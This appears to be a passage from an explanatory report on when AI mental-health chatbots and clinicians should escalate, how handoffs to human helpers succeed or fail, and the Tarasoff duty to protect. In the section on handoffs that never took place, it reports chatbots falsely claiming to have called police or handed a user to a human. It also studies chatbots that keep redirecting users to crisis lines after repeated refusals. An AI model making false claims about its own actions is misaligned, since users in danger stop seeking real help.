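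*Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* (Simon, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) presents one of the better models. The 5% of mental health visits with the highest scores accounted for 43% of later suicide attempts and 48% of suicide deaths. Still, only 5.4% of the patients in that group attempted suicide within 90 days, and 0.26% died by suicide. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* estimates that 34 in 35 predictions of suicide are false alarms.

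Machine learning has not solved the problem. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. Specificity was 91% to 95%, and sensitivity was 45% to 82%. They also calculated how often an alarm would be right if it multiplied a person's odds by ten. It would be right 0.1% of the time for suicide in the general population, and 66% of the time for repeated self-harm among patients who had just left hospital after harming themselves. An alarm could therefore justify visiting one of those patients but no action for someone in the general population.

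Spittal and colleagues conclude that such algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment first. They would instead have hospitals assess the needs of every patient treated for self-harm. A chatbot's task is easier in one respect, because a user may write that she plans to kill herself tonight, while the algorithms have to predict what a patient will do over months. Software may therefore be good at finding people who need attention now and still be unable to predict which of them will attempt suicide.

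The harm from a false alarm depends on the response to it, and some responses can hurt the people they are meant to protect. Between 2010 and 2015, US veterans with suicidal thoughts or a recent suicide attempt made 196,610 visits to emergency departments and urgent care, and 71.5% of the visits led to psychiatric hospitalisation. The estimated risk of an attempt in the next 12 months was 11.9% with hospitalisation and 12.0% without it, but the difference varied between patients. Among those who had attempted suicide within the past day, hospitalisation was associated with a risk 6.9 to 9.6 percentage points lower, depending on the diagnosis. Across all patients, it was associated with a lower risk for 28.1% and a higher risk for 24.0%.

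These data are observational, and 90% of the patients were men. The doctors who decided whom to admit may have known things missing from the records, so the figures do not prove that admission harmed a quarter of the patients. Still, they make it hard to regard admission as the safe choice whenever a clinician is unsure. All these patients had a real problem, so any mistake was in how strongly the doctors responded. If a needless admission does a quarter as much harm as a miss, the threshold for admission is 20%, ten times the threshold in the first example.

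Over-referral also harms people outside the conversation. A telephone nurse who sends a caller to the emergency department as a precaution lengthens the wait for people already there. A needless referral to a psychiatrist takes an appointment from someone else, who may have waited months for it. The referring service's records don't show these effects, so a developer who looks only at its own figures will set *F* too low.

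False alarms also make true ones less useful, because people stop responding to alarms in general. Hospital staff learn to dismiss warnings that are usually wrong, and many therapists ignore progress feedback. If clinicians act on only half of a system's escalations, each escalation prevents half as many misses, and the threshold for escalating rises from 2.0% to 3.8%. If a developer responds to ignored alarms by making the system raise more of them, the problem will probably get worse.

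Users may also stop confiding in a system that keeps sending them elsewhere, but the evidence is anecdotal. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) collected accounts from people who had used AI in a mental health crisis. One was frustrated that the system mostly kept telling them to call a helpline, and went to sleep without calling. In all, 16% of respondents simply went to sleep after talking to an AI system. The paper treats this as a worse outcome than taking a positive step, but also as a sign that the immediate danger had eased.

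*Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) examines how people experience an AI system refusing to continue a conversation about mental health. One participant was wary of 988, the American crisis line, because it had once checked their location. A mental health professional said that someone who gets only a crisis number may feel that the AI is "hanging up on them". *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026) argues that a teenager who opens up for the first time and receives a standard helpline message may be less willing to seek help later. It blames developers' fear of liability. A company that worries about lawsuits has reason to give full weight to every missed crisis and ignore the users it discourages, though a company that wants people to keep chatting has the opposite incentive.

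*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, then refused outside help up to ten times. The chatbots made a referral in every conversation, nearly always in the first reply. They asked what was stopping her in only 2% of the 8,818 later replies that urged her to seek help. Some chatbots dropped the subject after one refusal, and others repeated the advice after all ten.

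A person who distrusts crisis lines learns nothing from hearing the number again, but asking why she distrusts them might lead to help she would accept. No real users took part in the experiment, however, so it can't show whether repeated referrals make people say less. *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm*, a systematic review by Kelly, Franz and colleagues (2026), calls for studies of how chatbots' responses affect clinical outcomes. It also found the opposite problem, that chatbots were slow to refer people to crisis resources and human support. Nobody yet knows how many people stop talking about their distress after being redirected, so a developer should not raise the threshold for referral because of these accounts alone, which are a better reason to change how the system refers people.

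### Whether a missed death outweighs the rest

Many people would reject this way of counting because a death is irreversible and a needless referral is a nuisance. They would have a system escalate whenever there is any doubt. Michigan Public's account of a woman named Rottenberg, who told only ChatGPT about her agony before her death, strengthens their argument. If a therapist misses something, a colleague, a family doctor or a relative of the patient may catch it, but when a person has confided only in software, nobody else knows there is a problem.

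The formula can account for this with a larger *M*. But an unlimited *M* gives a threshold of zero, so the system would escalate all million conversations, and the 1,500 people at risk would wait in a queue with 998,500 others. Anyone who objects to that result accepts that *M* has a limit, so the disagreement is about how high that limit is.

Missing a case also does much less harm, on average, than a death, because most people at risk do not die and a human cannot save everyone who would. Follow-up calls and similar contact reduce suicide attempts by about 17%, according to a meta-analysis used in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, 2021). If they reduce deaths by the same proportion, then among people with a 0.26% chance of dying within 90 days, like the highest-scoring patients in the study by Simon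 and colleagues, the calls would prevent about one death for every 2,260 people reached.

If one death is as bad as a million needless referrals, *M* is about 440*F*, and the threshold falls from 2% to 0.23%. Both settings of the software are then far better than no escalation. The specific setting is still better than the sensitive one, which finds 60 more people but raises 129,805 more false alarms. That is 2,163 for each additional person, so the sensitive setting is worth using only if *M* exceeds 2,163*F*. With a therapy that halves the risk, *M* would be about 1,400*F*, which is still too low. If a death is as bad as ten million needless referrals, the sensitive setting becomes the better one even with the calls. The calculation leaves out the harm of attempts that people survive, and including it would raise *M* somewhat.

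The strength of the case for caution therefore depends on the kind of escalation. A crisis number below an ordinary reply takes most users a second to read. One death may well outweigh ten million such seconds, and a developer can show the number freely as long as the conversation continues. The case is weakest when escalation leads to a police visit or a night in hospital, because these are far more burdensome and harm the same frightened people whom the caution is meant to protect.

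Ross and colleagues provide the best published support for accepting many false alarms. They simulated American adults who have a primary care doctor, and asked how accurately a model must predict suicide attempts for acting on its predictions to be worth the money, at up to $150,000 per year of healthy life gained. Follow-up calls costing $96 per patient a year were worthwhile if at least 0.8% of the alarms were true. Cognitive behavioural therapy, at $1,088, needed 1.7%. Several existing models exceed both thresholds. Doctors already act on similar odds elsewhere, since American guidelines recommend offering anticoagulants to patients with an irregular heartbeat once their yearly risk of stroke exceeds 0.6% to 2%.

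This is compatible with the verdict of Spittal and colleagues that the models are too inaccurate to use, because they judged how well the models sort patients, whereas Ross and colleagues asked whether acting on a poor sort is worthwhile. A prediction that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on if the action is cheap and works. The weak point is the evidence that the calls and the therapy work, which comes mostly from people who sought help at an emergency department, often after an attempt. Nobody knew whether patients selected by an algorithm would benefit as much. If the benefit is half as large, both thresholds double. The simulation also leaves out any harm from alarming someone needlessly.

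The gains are also modest. With a sensitivity of 25% and a specificity of 95%, the calls would prevent about six attempts a year among 100,000 people, and roughly 850 people would have to be contacted for each attempt prevented. That may be worthwhile for a health service that can make the calls, but it would not be for one whose few clinicians have to leave more urgent cases to make them. The 0.8% can't be compared directly with the 0.9% of true alarms in the example, because a true alarm there means someone is talking about suicide, and most people who do so will not attempt it.

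### Asking first

The calculation so far includes only two options for the system, escalating or doing nothing. Clinicians have many more, and the least burdensome is to ask a question. If a user writes that a deadline is killing him, the system can ask whether he means it, and he can answer in one line.

Suppose that a clarifying question costs a hundredth of a needless referral. It correctly identifies 90% of the people at risk and correctly clears 95% of the others. These numbers are invented. With *M* at 50*F*, the expected loss from asking, and then escalating if the answer is worrying, is

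0.01*F* + 0.1*p* × 50*F* + 0.05(1 − *p*)*F*

The terms are the burden of asking the question, the people at risk whom it wrongly clears, and the people it escalates needlessly. Asking is better than doing nothing when *p* is above about 0.13%, and better than escalating immediately when *p* is below about 16%. These two thresholds replace the single threshold of 2%. The system leaves the most ordinary conversations alone, asks in a wide middle range, and escalates immediately only when the danger is fairly clear.

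With *M* at 440*F*, the range for asking runs from 0.015% to about 2%. The system then asks about much fainter signs, and it stops relying on the question sooner, because a wrongly reassuring answer does more harm. The next table applies this to the million conversations, assuming the sensitive setting flags everything the specific setting does.

| What the system does | People missed | Needless escalations | Total cost if *M* = 50*F* | Total cost if *M* = 440*F* |
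|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never escalates | 1,500 | 0 | 75,000*F* | 660,000*F* |
| Escalates every alarm from the sensitive setting | 120 | 149,775 | 155,775*F* | 202,575*F* |
| Escalates every alarm from the specific setting | 180 | 19,970 | 28,970*F* | 99,170*F* |
| Asks first after every alarm from the specific setting | 312 | 999 | 16,812*F* | 138,492*F* |
| Escalates alarms from the specific setting, asks after the sensitive setting's other alarms | 126 | 26,460 | 34,059*F* | 83,199*F* |

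At the lower value of *M*, the best policy is to ask before every escalation, which removes 95% of the needless escalations. At the higher value, the best policy is to escalate the clearer cases at once and ask first only in the doubtful ones. This second policy misses only six more people than the sensitive setting does alone, and makes less than a fifth as many needless escalations. People who worry about missed deaths and people who worry about over-referral could both accept it.

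Real questions may work less well, since people in danger sometimes deny it. If the question identified only 70% of the people at risk, asking first would be slightly worse than escalating every alarm from the specific setting, even at the lower value of *M*. Some evidence suggests that further questions help. Among 2,744 primary care patients, 13 showed suicidal behaviour within 30 days of a screening. Adding questions to the single item about suicide on a depression questionnaire made it easier to identify the patients most likely to show such behaviour, without missing more of them, but 13 people are too few for a precise estimate.

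The wording and timing of a safety question matter too. Scult and colleagues describe how Grow Therapy's AI coach may ask a user who talks about conflict with a partner whether she feels safe at home. The question follows naturally from what she has said, so she can answer it without feeling that the conversation has become a safety procedure. The coach was also sending users with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources, and asking them a question would have been a gentler way to sort them.

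An AI system can take other steps between asking a question and making a referral. A second model can reread a flagged message to separate a figure of speech from a threat, without burdening the user. If the matter can wait, the system can send a clinician a written question while it continues the conversation. It can also ask someone who has refused a crisis line whether there is a friend she would rather call. Developers cannot make some decisions this way, because the law may require a therapist to warn others of a threat.

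An answer should change the system's estimate, but later evidence should be able to outweigh it. If someone says that he is fine and an hour later asks how many tablets are dangerous, the earlier answer should count for little. In the fictional case, the skipped lunch alone justified asking the patient what she usually ate, but not calling the supervisor. Asking would have taken a minute, several weeks before she mentioned the vomiting.

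## Handing a person over so that they reach help

Many handoffs fail because the person never reaches the new helper, even when the decision to refer was sound. The trainee in the fictional case booked the appointments together with the student and checked that she went.

### Where people drop out

A handoff has five steps: the person agrees to it, someone contacts the new helper, the new helper receives the information, the new helper accepts responsibility, and someone confirms that the person arrived. If 80% of the people who reach each step get through it, only about a third get through all five.

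Many people decline a referral when it is offered. *Screening and Referral Care Delivery Services and Unmet Health-Related Social Needs* (Ruiz Escobar, Pathak and Blanchard, 2021) reviews 35 American studies of clinics that asked patients about problems such as hunger or bad housing and referred them for help. In one study, children's clinics in Pennsylvania identified 122 patients whose families were short of food and offered them a referral to an organisation that helps with benefit applications. Only 32 accepted, and one of those enrolled in the federal food benefit, though some of the others may not have been eligible.

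People who agree to a referral may still never make contact. The review includes a randomised trial in Seattle with 246 children from low-income families who were candidates for Head Start, a federal programme for young children. When the clinic made the referral directly, 41% connected with the programme, compared with 18% when it left the contact to the family. Attendance was also higher with direct referral, at 25% compared with 11%, but three quarters of the directly referred children still did not attend.

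If the information doesn't arrive, the person has to repeat a painful story, and the new helper may never learn of an earlier overdose. The person can also go without care because each helper believes the other is responsible. A therapist may stop monitoring a patient on the day she sends the referral, while the new service does nothing for him until his first appointment six weeks later. The supervisor in the fictional case avoided this by keeping the clinic responsible for the student until the service had seen her.

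Without confirmation, nobody learns which of the other steps failed. A person can also arrive and still not get the help they need. Ruiz Escobar and colleagues describe a Colorado programme that switched to direct referral and raised the share of patients who connected with a food charity from 5% to 75%. Yet only 6% of the 1,586 patients it referred enrolled in the food benefit. Staff who counted only connections would have thought the problem was solved. These figures are rough, because nearly all the studies in the review had a high risk of bias.

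### Whether a personal introduction helps

A common remedy is the warm handoff, in which the first helper connects the person directly to the next one. In a clinic, a doctor may bring a psychologist into the room before the patient leaves. Children Now (2025) describes a phone version in which the helper and a parent prepare the parent's questions, call the agency together, make sure the parent understands what will happen next, and talk about the call afterwards.

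The most informative test was a randomised trial at two large hospitals in the American Midwest, with smokers who planned to stay off cigarettes after discharge. For one group, hospital staff called a quitline, a telephone service that helps people stop smoking, from the bedside and handed the patient the phone (a "warm handoff"). For the other group, they faxed the quitline a referral on the day of discharge. The warm handoff enrolled 99.6% of patients and the fax 59.6%. Six months later, tests confirmed that 25.4% of the warm handoff group and 25.3% of the fax group had stopped smoking.

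So the warm handoff enrolled far more patients but didn't improve their health. The trial doesn't show why. The extra patients it enrolled may have been the least interested in the quitline's help, or the quitline may have added little to the counselling they had already had in hospital. After discharge, more patients in the fax group also used medication to help them stop smoking (32% against 25%), which may have made up for some of the missed calls. The warm handoff cost the hospitals less, so it was still the better way to enrol people.

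In mental health care, the evidence comes mainly from patients' records, and it conflicts. In *Warm Handoffs and Attendance at Initial Integrated Behavioral Health Appointments*, Pace, Gergen-Barnett and colleagues analysed 2,690 referrals at a Boston hospital, 21% of them warm handoffs. Overall, 40% of patients attended their first appointment, and those with a warm handoff were no more likely to attend (odds ratio 0.96, 95% CI 0.79 to 1.18). Waiting time predicted attendance best. Patients came more often if the appointment was within 30 days, and more often still if it was on the same day.

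By contrast, *Brief introductions to increase engagement with integrated psychology services in primary care* (Tobin, DePascale and colleagues, 2025) reports a large difference with a shorter version, in which a member of the psychology team briefly meets a patient who cannot stay for another appointment and schedules a later visit. Of 171 patients, 80.3% of those who had this introduction completed a visit, compared with 57.1% of the rest.

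Neither study assigned patients at random, and differences in which patients got an introduction could explain much of the disagreement. Suppose that introductions make no difference, and that 80% of keen patients attend but only 40% of reluctant ones. If three quarters of the patients who get an introduction are keen, and only a quarter of the others are, attendance will be 70% with an introduction and 50% without. If doctors mostly introduce reluctant patients instead, so that the proportions are swapped, the two figures will be reversed.

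Pace and colleagues suspect that doctors in Boston did that, which could have hidden a real benefit. In the study by Tobin and colleagues, an introduction happened only if the patient could spare a few minutes and a colleague remembered to call the psychology team. That probably favoured patients who would have come anyway.

The introductions also varied. Pace and colleagues point out that in a busy clinic, the psychologist or social worker may not have time to build rapport, offer brief counselling and explain the service. *What's in a WHO?* outlines a study of ten San Diego clinics that looks separately at what happens in the introduction and how long the patient then waits.

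Random assignment removes the selection problem, but the only randomized study in this area measured only intentions. Fountaine, Iyar and Lutes (2023), in *Examining the Utility of a Telehealth Warm Handoff in Integrated Primary Care*, showed 560 students one of three videos of a doctor making a referral in an online appointment. Compared with an ordinary referral to an outside service, a warm handoff raised the odds that a student expected to accept the referral by about 42%, and the odds that they expected to continue treatment by 87%. This shows at least that an introduction can appeal to people through a screen. But Nepal and colleagues point out that efforts to promote help-seeking have improved people's attitudes without, on average, changing what they do.

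*Warm Handoffs for Improving Client Receipt of Services* (2021), a systematic review, screened more than 32,000 titles and abstracts and found only five studies that met its criteria. In three of them, more clients received the service after a warm handoff. Three of the five studies concerned referrals from addiction treatment to self-help groups, so their results may not apply to someone who needs a psychiatrist.

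A warm handoff probably gets more people to the first contact, especially when they would otherwise have to arrange it themselves, but no good evidence shows that it makes them healthier. A service should record both whether people arrive and how they are doing some months later. If more people arrive but do no better, a warmer introduction won't help, because the problem is the treatment or who gets it. If few people arrive, shortening the wait may help more than improving the introduction.

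### What the next helper needs to know

The best-studied format for passing on information is I-PASS, an acronym for its five items. Hospitals developed it for junior doctors handing over patients at the end of a shift.

*Illness severity* comes first, so that the receiver knows how quickly to act before reading the rest. The *patient summary* covers what brought the person in and what has happened since. The *action list* gives the remaining tasks, preferably with a name and a time for each. *Situation awareness and contingency plans* cover what might go wrong and what to do if it does. The sender can write these four items alone, but the last item, *synthesis by the receiver*, requires the new helper to repeat the main points in her own words and ask questions.

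Suppose the student had mentioned the vomiting to an AI system that her university clinic runs for anxious students. The system's note to the clinician on duty might read:

| Item | Note |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | Urgent. Needs a call from a clinician today. No sign of an immediate emergency. |
| Patient summary | Student, 20, has used the service for anxiety for six weeks. She wrote today that she has made herself vomit after dinner most days since the spring. Three weeks ago she mentioned skipping lunch. She says she has never fainted and has no thoughts of suicide. Not known: weight, medication, other illnesses. |
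| Action list | Clinician: call her before 5 p.m. and arrange a medical check within days. System: keep the conversation open and give no advice about eating. |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | She agreed to the call but does not want her parents to know. If she does not answer, the system will ask her for a better time. If she reports fainting or chest pain, it will tell her to call emergency services and will alert you again. |
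| Synthesis by the receiver | Please reply with your main concern and the time you will call. The case stays open with the system until you do. |

The last item combines two of the five steps of a handoff, because the clinician's reply shows that she has understood the note and accepts the case. Until the clinician replies, the system should tell the student that it has sent a note and is waiting for an answer, not that a clinician is looking after her.

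The first large test of I-PASS compared the six months before doctors learned the method with six months afterwards, across 10,740 admissions to nine children's units in the United States and Canada. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and harm caused by errors fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. Harm that was not due to errors hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the reviewers had become more lenient. Each handoff still took about two and a half minutes. But the study had no control group, and the doctors also got workshops, role-play and feedback, so the improvement can't be attributed to the format alone.

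ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022) describes a later programme that used outside coaches to extend the method to 32 hospitals between 2015 and 2017. Medical Xpress' *Improved hospital 'handoffs' cut adverse events by almost half* (2022) suggests that the results were even better. However, the junior doctors reported the adverse events themselves, whereas nurses in the earlier study had reviewed the patients' records.

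In a randomised trial in six Argentine children's intensive care units, doctors' handoffs became more complete, but preventable harm was the same with and without the method, at 60.4 events per 1,000 days in hospital. The margin of error runs from a 26% reduction to a 34% increase, so the trial only just rules out the 30% reduction seen in the first study. Similarly, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) report in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* that eight of nine quality measures were better after 18 months, but readmissions did not change significantly.

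I-PASS therefore improves handoffs fairly reliably, but it may or may not prevent harm. Doctors also tend to follow it less closely over time. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* (Tufts, Damron and Flesher, 2020) describes a children's department where this had happened. Only 13% of handoffs included the severity of the illness and 25% included a synthesis by the receiver, the two items that matter most in an urgent escalation. After the department retrained its doctors, 37% of handoffs included a synthesis, but still only 13% included severity.

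An AI system could do better than tired doctors here. Its developer can block any note that lacks a severity rating, and the system can detect when a clinician hasn't replied and call someone else. Accuracy is a harder problem, because a complete and well-organised note can still contain a mistake. Each statement in the summary should link to the user's own words, so that the clinician can check the important ones without reading weeks of conversation. In the Boston trial of AMIE, the patient's doctor often had no chance to read even the summary before the appointment.

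### Four ways to connect a user to a person

A chatbot can bring in a human in at least four ways, which leave different amounts of work to the user.

| Design | Who makes contact | What the human knows at the start | What the developer can confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline number on the screen | The user | Nothing | That the number appeared |
| One-tap calling | The user, with a tap | Nothing | That she tapped |
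| Live transfer to a counsellor | The system | The conversation or a note, if she agrees | That the two of them spoke |
| Alert to a clinician who knows her | The system, then the clinician | Her history and a note | That the clinician responded |

A hotline number takes very little to provide and works for anonymous users. Chatbots reliably supply one in simple tests, although some models detect a crisis and still offer no resource. In the scripted conversations of Nepal and colleagues, 99.8% of first referrals named a specific resource, such as a crisis line. But the user must then take every step herself, when she may be least able to. According to the same paper, only a minority of people call when a search engine shows them a crisis line.

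One-tap calling saves a person from dialling, which may matter to someone who is shaking or drunk, but it does not address reluctance to call. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, a third of respondents had turned to AI because they feared that people would judge them, and 26% because they did not want to burden anyone. A button that opens a text conversation might suit them better than one that starts a phone call. The developer would still need the crisis line's cooperation to learn whether anyone reached the service.

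Live transfer is the closest equivalent of a warm handoff. A counsellor joins the conversation, the system tells the user, and the user does not have to start again. Someone has to staff the service day and night, and a user who agrees to talk to a person and then waits 20 minutes may leave. For a person in serious trouble, this transfer is only the first of several. SAMHSA's *Evidence-Based Practices in Crisis Care* (2025), a webinar from the American agency responsible for mental health services, describes the usual sequence. A counsellor on the 988 crisis line may hand the caller to a mobile team or a stabilisation centre, the team to a crisis facility or an outpatient clinic, and the facility to an outpatient clinic. The caller can drop out at each stage. American law requires crisis line staff to have training in follow-up, according to SAMHSA, but the webinar gives no figures for how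 many callers get a follow-up call or complete a transfer.

An alert to a clinician who already knows the user keeps the most information and makes it clearest who is responsible. Grow Therapy's coach sends such an alert when it rates the risk as high. But this design only works for people who have a clinician. A third of the respondents in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* said they had no access to a professional or a friend at the time of their crisis. Some of them had a regular therapist, who was presumably asleep or seeing other patients.

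### How many users follow a chatbot's referral

That survey also has some of the few figures on what people do after a chatbot refers them. Chatbots recommend helplines most, but none of the 53 respondents reported contacting one, including those whose chatbot had recommended one repeatedly. After the conversation, 20% sought professional care, 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer, and 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested.

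The zero is less damning than it looks, because only four respondents had turned to AI while actively suicidal. Most of the others were dealing with a quarrel, a bereavement or a worsening illness, for which a crisis line may not have been the obvious choice, and more than half of the sample had never tried one. But people whom a chatbot had failed may be missing from the survey, since respondents chose their most memorable experience and 79% were satisfied with it. Without a comparison group, the survey also can't show that the conversation led anyone to see a professional.

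Even so, these results are a reason to offer more than one source of help. A user who won't call a stranger may be willing to write to her therapist or sister, and the system can help her decide what to say. The mental health experts interviewed for the survey suggested asking whether she has somewhere to go or someone to see tomorrow, and rehearsing the conversation with her. This takes longer than showing a phone number but, unlike the number, it addresses the fear of being judged.

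### Agreeing to the handoff beforehand

A consent form is hard to read in a crisis. *Considering patient safety in autonomous e-mental health systems* (Tielman, Neerincx and colleagues, 2019) proposes a protocol for automatic referral that settles consent before treatment starts. The patient is told that the system may contact a human caregiver and agrees to this. The caregiver must also know the patient and have the patient's contact details from the start, unless a caregiver can take over inside the program.

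When the system detects a problem it can't handle and a caregiver can step in directly, the system tells the patient that a human is about to take over, and the caregiver continues the conversation. If no caregiver can step in, the protocol depends on whether the situation is a crisis.

In a crisis, the system alerts the caregiver, tells the patient that it has done so, and says when she can expect to hear from someone. The stated time matters because caregivers can't always respond quickly, and a patient who hears nothing may conclude that she has been forgotten. The system also gives her a way to reach the caregiver herself, in case she can do it faster or the connection fails, and suggests ways to stay safe in the meantime.

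Outside a crisis, the system asks the patient to contact the caregiver and also sends the caregiver a message. The caregiver gets in touch only if the patient has not done so within a set time. This leaves the patient in charge without making her safety depend on her motivation. It also means that the caregiver expects her call and will notice if it doesn't come.

Tielman and colleagues based the protocol on earlier safety procedures and interviews with eight experts, and did not test it with patients. *Co-design of a single session intervention chatbot for people on waitlists*, about a chatbot for people awaiting eating disorder treatment, offers some support. Participants who had experienced an eating disorder wanted the chatbot to explain at the start that it would alert others, such as the treating doctor, if it found a risk. This warning will probably make some users more guarded, but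 a user who learns of the rule only after it is applied to her has more reason to feel betrayed and may say nothing next time.

A system cannot refer a user automatically if it does not know who she is. For this case, Tielman and colleagues propose a second protocol, which tries to persuade users to refer themselves. If the user is willing, the system gives her the contact details. If she is doubtful and the problem is at least moderately serious, it argues for seeking help. If she firmly refuses and the problem is mild or moderate, it accepts her decision but still gives her the contact details, because pressing her might harden her refusal. If she firmly refuses and the problem is severe, it still tries to persuade her, because there is little to lose.

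The team tested these strategies with 160 people recruited online, who imagined having sleeping problems and then chatted with a virtual agent. Persuasion increased the intention to seek help among those whose scenario made them doubtful or unwilling. For those already willing, it had no effect beyond that of giving contact details. Again, the study measured intentions, and it concerned a much milder problem than a suicidal crisis. It still suggests that a system should find out how a user feels about getting help before choosing how to suggest it. About 80% of participants named money as their main reason for not seeking care, and a list of free services would address that better than encouragement.

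### Handoffs that never took place

A failed handoff is especially dangerous when the user believes it has happened. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) summarises a lawsuit over the suicide of Zane Shamblin in mid-2025. His parents allege that he talked with ChatGPT for four hours before his death, and that the chatbot displayed a message about handing him over to a human but did not connect him to anyone.

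Whatever the court decides, tests show that models do make such claims. In *Protective Capacity Hallucination*, Lee (2026) assigned eight models the role of assistant at places such as a bar or a water park, without telling them what they could and couldn't do, then presented them with injuries and disputes in 100 sessions per scenario. In one scenario, someone hits a customer on the forehead with a bottle. When both parties spoke, seven of the models claimed in at least 98% of sessions that they would or could take some action beyond their abilities, such as calling the police. The eighth, GPT-5.6, did so in 61%. When only the victim described the incident, five of the eight models did so in 1% of sessions or fewer.

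None of the models made a false claim when one person described violence by a partner, and all of them referred the user to a crisis line in at least 76% of sessions. Lee concludes that safety training has given models a ready response to domestic violence but not to a bar fight, where they improvise. The models may also have been following their assigned role. The study counted an offer to help contact the management as a false claim, although a real bar might give its assistant a way to do that. The rates therefore don't measure how often products on the market mislead people in danger, but they do show that models are prone to this error when their role has no stated limits.

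Having someone present to help did not reliably prevent false claims. In a scenario about a coffee burn on a flight, Llama made false claims in 33% of sessions with the passenger alone and in none with a crew member present. Grok's rate rose from 0% to 100% when the crew member was present.

A false handoff can do more harm than no handoff, because a user who thinks help is coming stops looking for it. Developers can reduce the risk by telling the model exactly which actions it can take. Better still, the software that makes the transfer should produce the message about it, so that users can see "a counsellor has joined" only after that has happened.

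### When nobody is free

Clinics have the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since a psychologist who is with one patient can't come out to meet another. The National Council for Mental Wellbeing's *Warm Handoffs for In-Person and Virtual Services* (2021) advises providers who can't always be available to set aside fixed blocks of time for introductions. If no introduction is possible, the next best option is to schedule the referral during the appointment or before the patient leaves. The Boston findings suggest choosing the earliest available appointment, even if another clinician would be a slightly better match.

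An AI system could do the same at two in the morning if the matter can wait. It could offer the user a call from a clinician at nine, let her choose what the clinician reads beforehand, and tell her plainly that no human has seen the conversation yet. A vague promise that someone will be in touch is much weaker, because she can't tell when it has been broken. The developer also needs a rule that if the clinician has not called by quarter past nine, the alert goes to a second person whose job that morning includes answering it.

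In the meantime, the system can help her get through the night. One respondent in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* described a chatbot as a bridge that kept them going until they could call their regular therapist in the morning. The system might suggest a way to calm down, help her put dangerous things out of reach, or ask whether a friend is awake. If she has named someone in advance, it might alert that person, as ChatGPT's trusted contact feature can. If she may be in immediate danger, a crisis line remains the best fallback because it is open when the clinic is closed. The system should offer to stay in the conversation while she calls.

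At half past nine, the system should ask her whether the call took place. If the clinician rang and she didn't answer, it can ask her why and arrange another time. If nobody rang, the service has broken its agreement with her, and the clinician on duty needs to know at once.

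## Telling others when someone is in danger

In the handoffs described so far, the person agrees or can refuse. Occasionally a therapist has to tell someone about a patient without the patient's consent, because the patient may kill himself or somebody else. The disclosure can take away the patient's privacy or freedom and end treatment that was helping him. American courts and legislatures have argued about these disclosures for fifty years, mostly over threats to other people. AI companies now face the same decision, but they know much less about the person than a therapist does.

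### From a duty to warn to a duty to protect

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but he plainly meant Tatiana Tarasoff. According to her parents' complaint, the psychologist and two colleagues decided that Poddar should go to a mental hospital for observation and asked the campus police to help. Officers detained him, thought he was rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. The head of psychiatry then stopped any further attempt to detain him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her on 27 October.

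The psychologist had recognised the danger, consulted colleagues and escalated the case, but the person at risk did not know she was in danger. Her parents sued. According to *The Tarasoff Rule* (Johnson, Persad and Sisti, 2014), the Supreme Court of California held in 1974 that therapists have a duty to warn people whom their patients foreseeably endanger, then reheard the case and replaced that duty with a broader duty to protect. Under the second decision, *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), a therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim once she determines that a patient presents a serious danger of violence, or should have determined it by the standards of her profession. The therapist may have to warn the victim, tell the police, or do whatever else is reasonably necessary.

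People ordinarily have no legal duty to control what someone else does or to warn anyone that person endangers. The court made an exception because a therapist has a special relationship with her patient. It compared her to a doctor, who can be liable for failing to warn a patient's family about a contagious disease.

Psychiatric organisations objected that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The court replied that a therapist needs only the ordinary skill of her profession, and that hindsight alone cannot prove negligence. The therapists in this case had predicted the killing. The court called needless warnings "a reasonable price to pay for the lives of possible victims". It also distinguished warnings from detention, which harms the patient much more and needs stronger proof. Under the threshold rule, a warning has a lower cost *F* than detention, so a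 smaller probability of violence justifies it.

The defendants also argued that patients would stop confiding in therapists who might repeat what they said. The court took this seriously but thought the harm from a warning was too uncertain to outweigh a threat to someone's life. It had no data on how many patients would avoid treatment.

### One duty, many state laws

The ruling applied only in California, and other states adopted different rules. A 2012 count by the economist Griffin Edwards, used by Johnson and colleagues, found that 33 states required therapists to warn or protect, 23 by statute and ten through court decisions. Another 11 permitted therapists to break confidentiality but did not require it, and six gave no guidance. A 2002 count by Herbert and colleagues found 27 states that imposed a duty, nine that permitted disclosure and 13 that gave no guidance. The counts differ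 partly because Edwards included states whose courts had merely said they would recognise the duty in a suitable case.

A permissive law protects a therapist from liability for breaking confidentiality to give a warning, but it doesn't necessarily protect her if she stays silent and turns out to be wrong. In a state with no guidance, the patient could sue her for giving a warning, or the victim could sue her for staying silent. Fear of being sued for a warning is reasonable, since *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* mentions a psychiatrist whom a court held liable for breach of confidentiality after one. Professionals lobbied for clearer statutes, and 37 states had one by about 2006.

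Many of these statutes narrowed the duty to protect again. According to *Tarasoff at Twenty-Five*, a warning alone always fulfills the duty, and no state requires a therapist to have a patient committed. A therapist can therefore satisfy the law with one phone call, even if she thinks it will do little to stop the patient.

### What a clinician does

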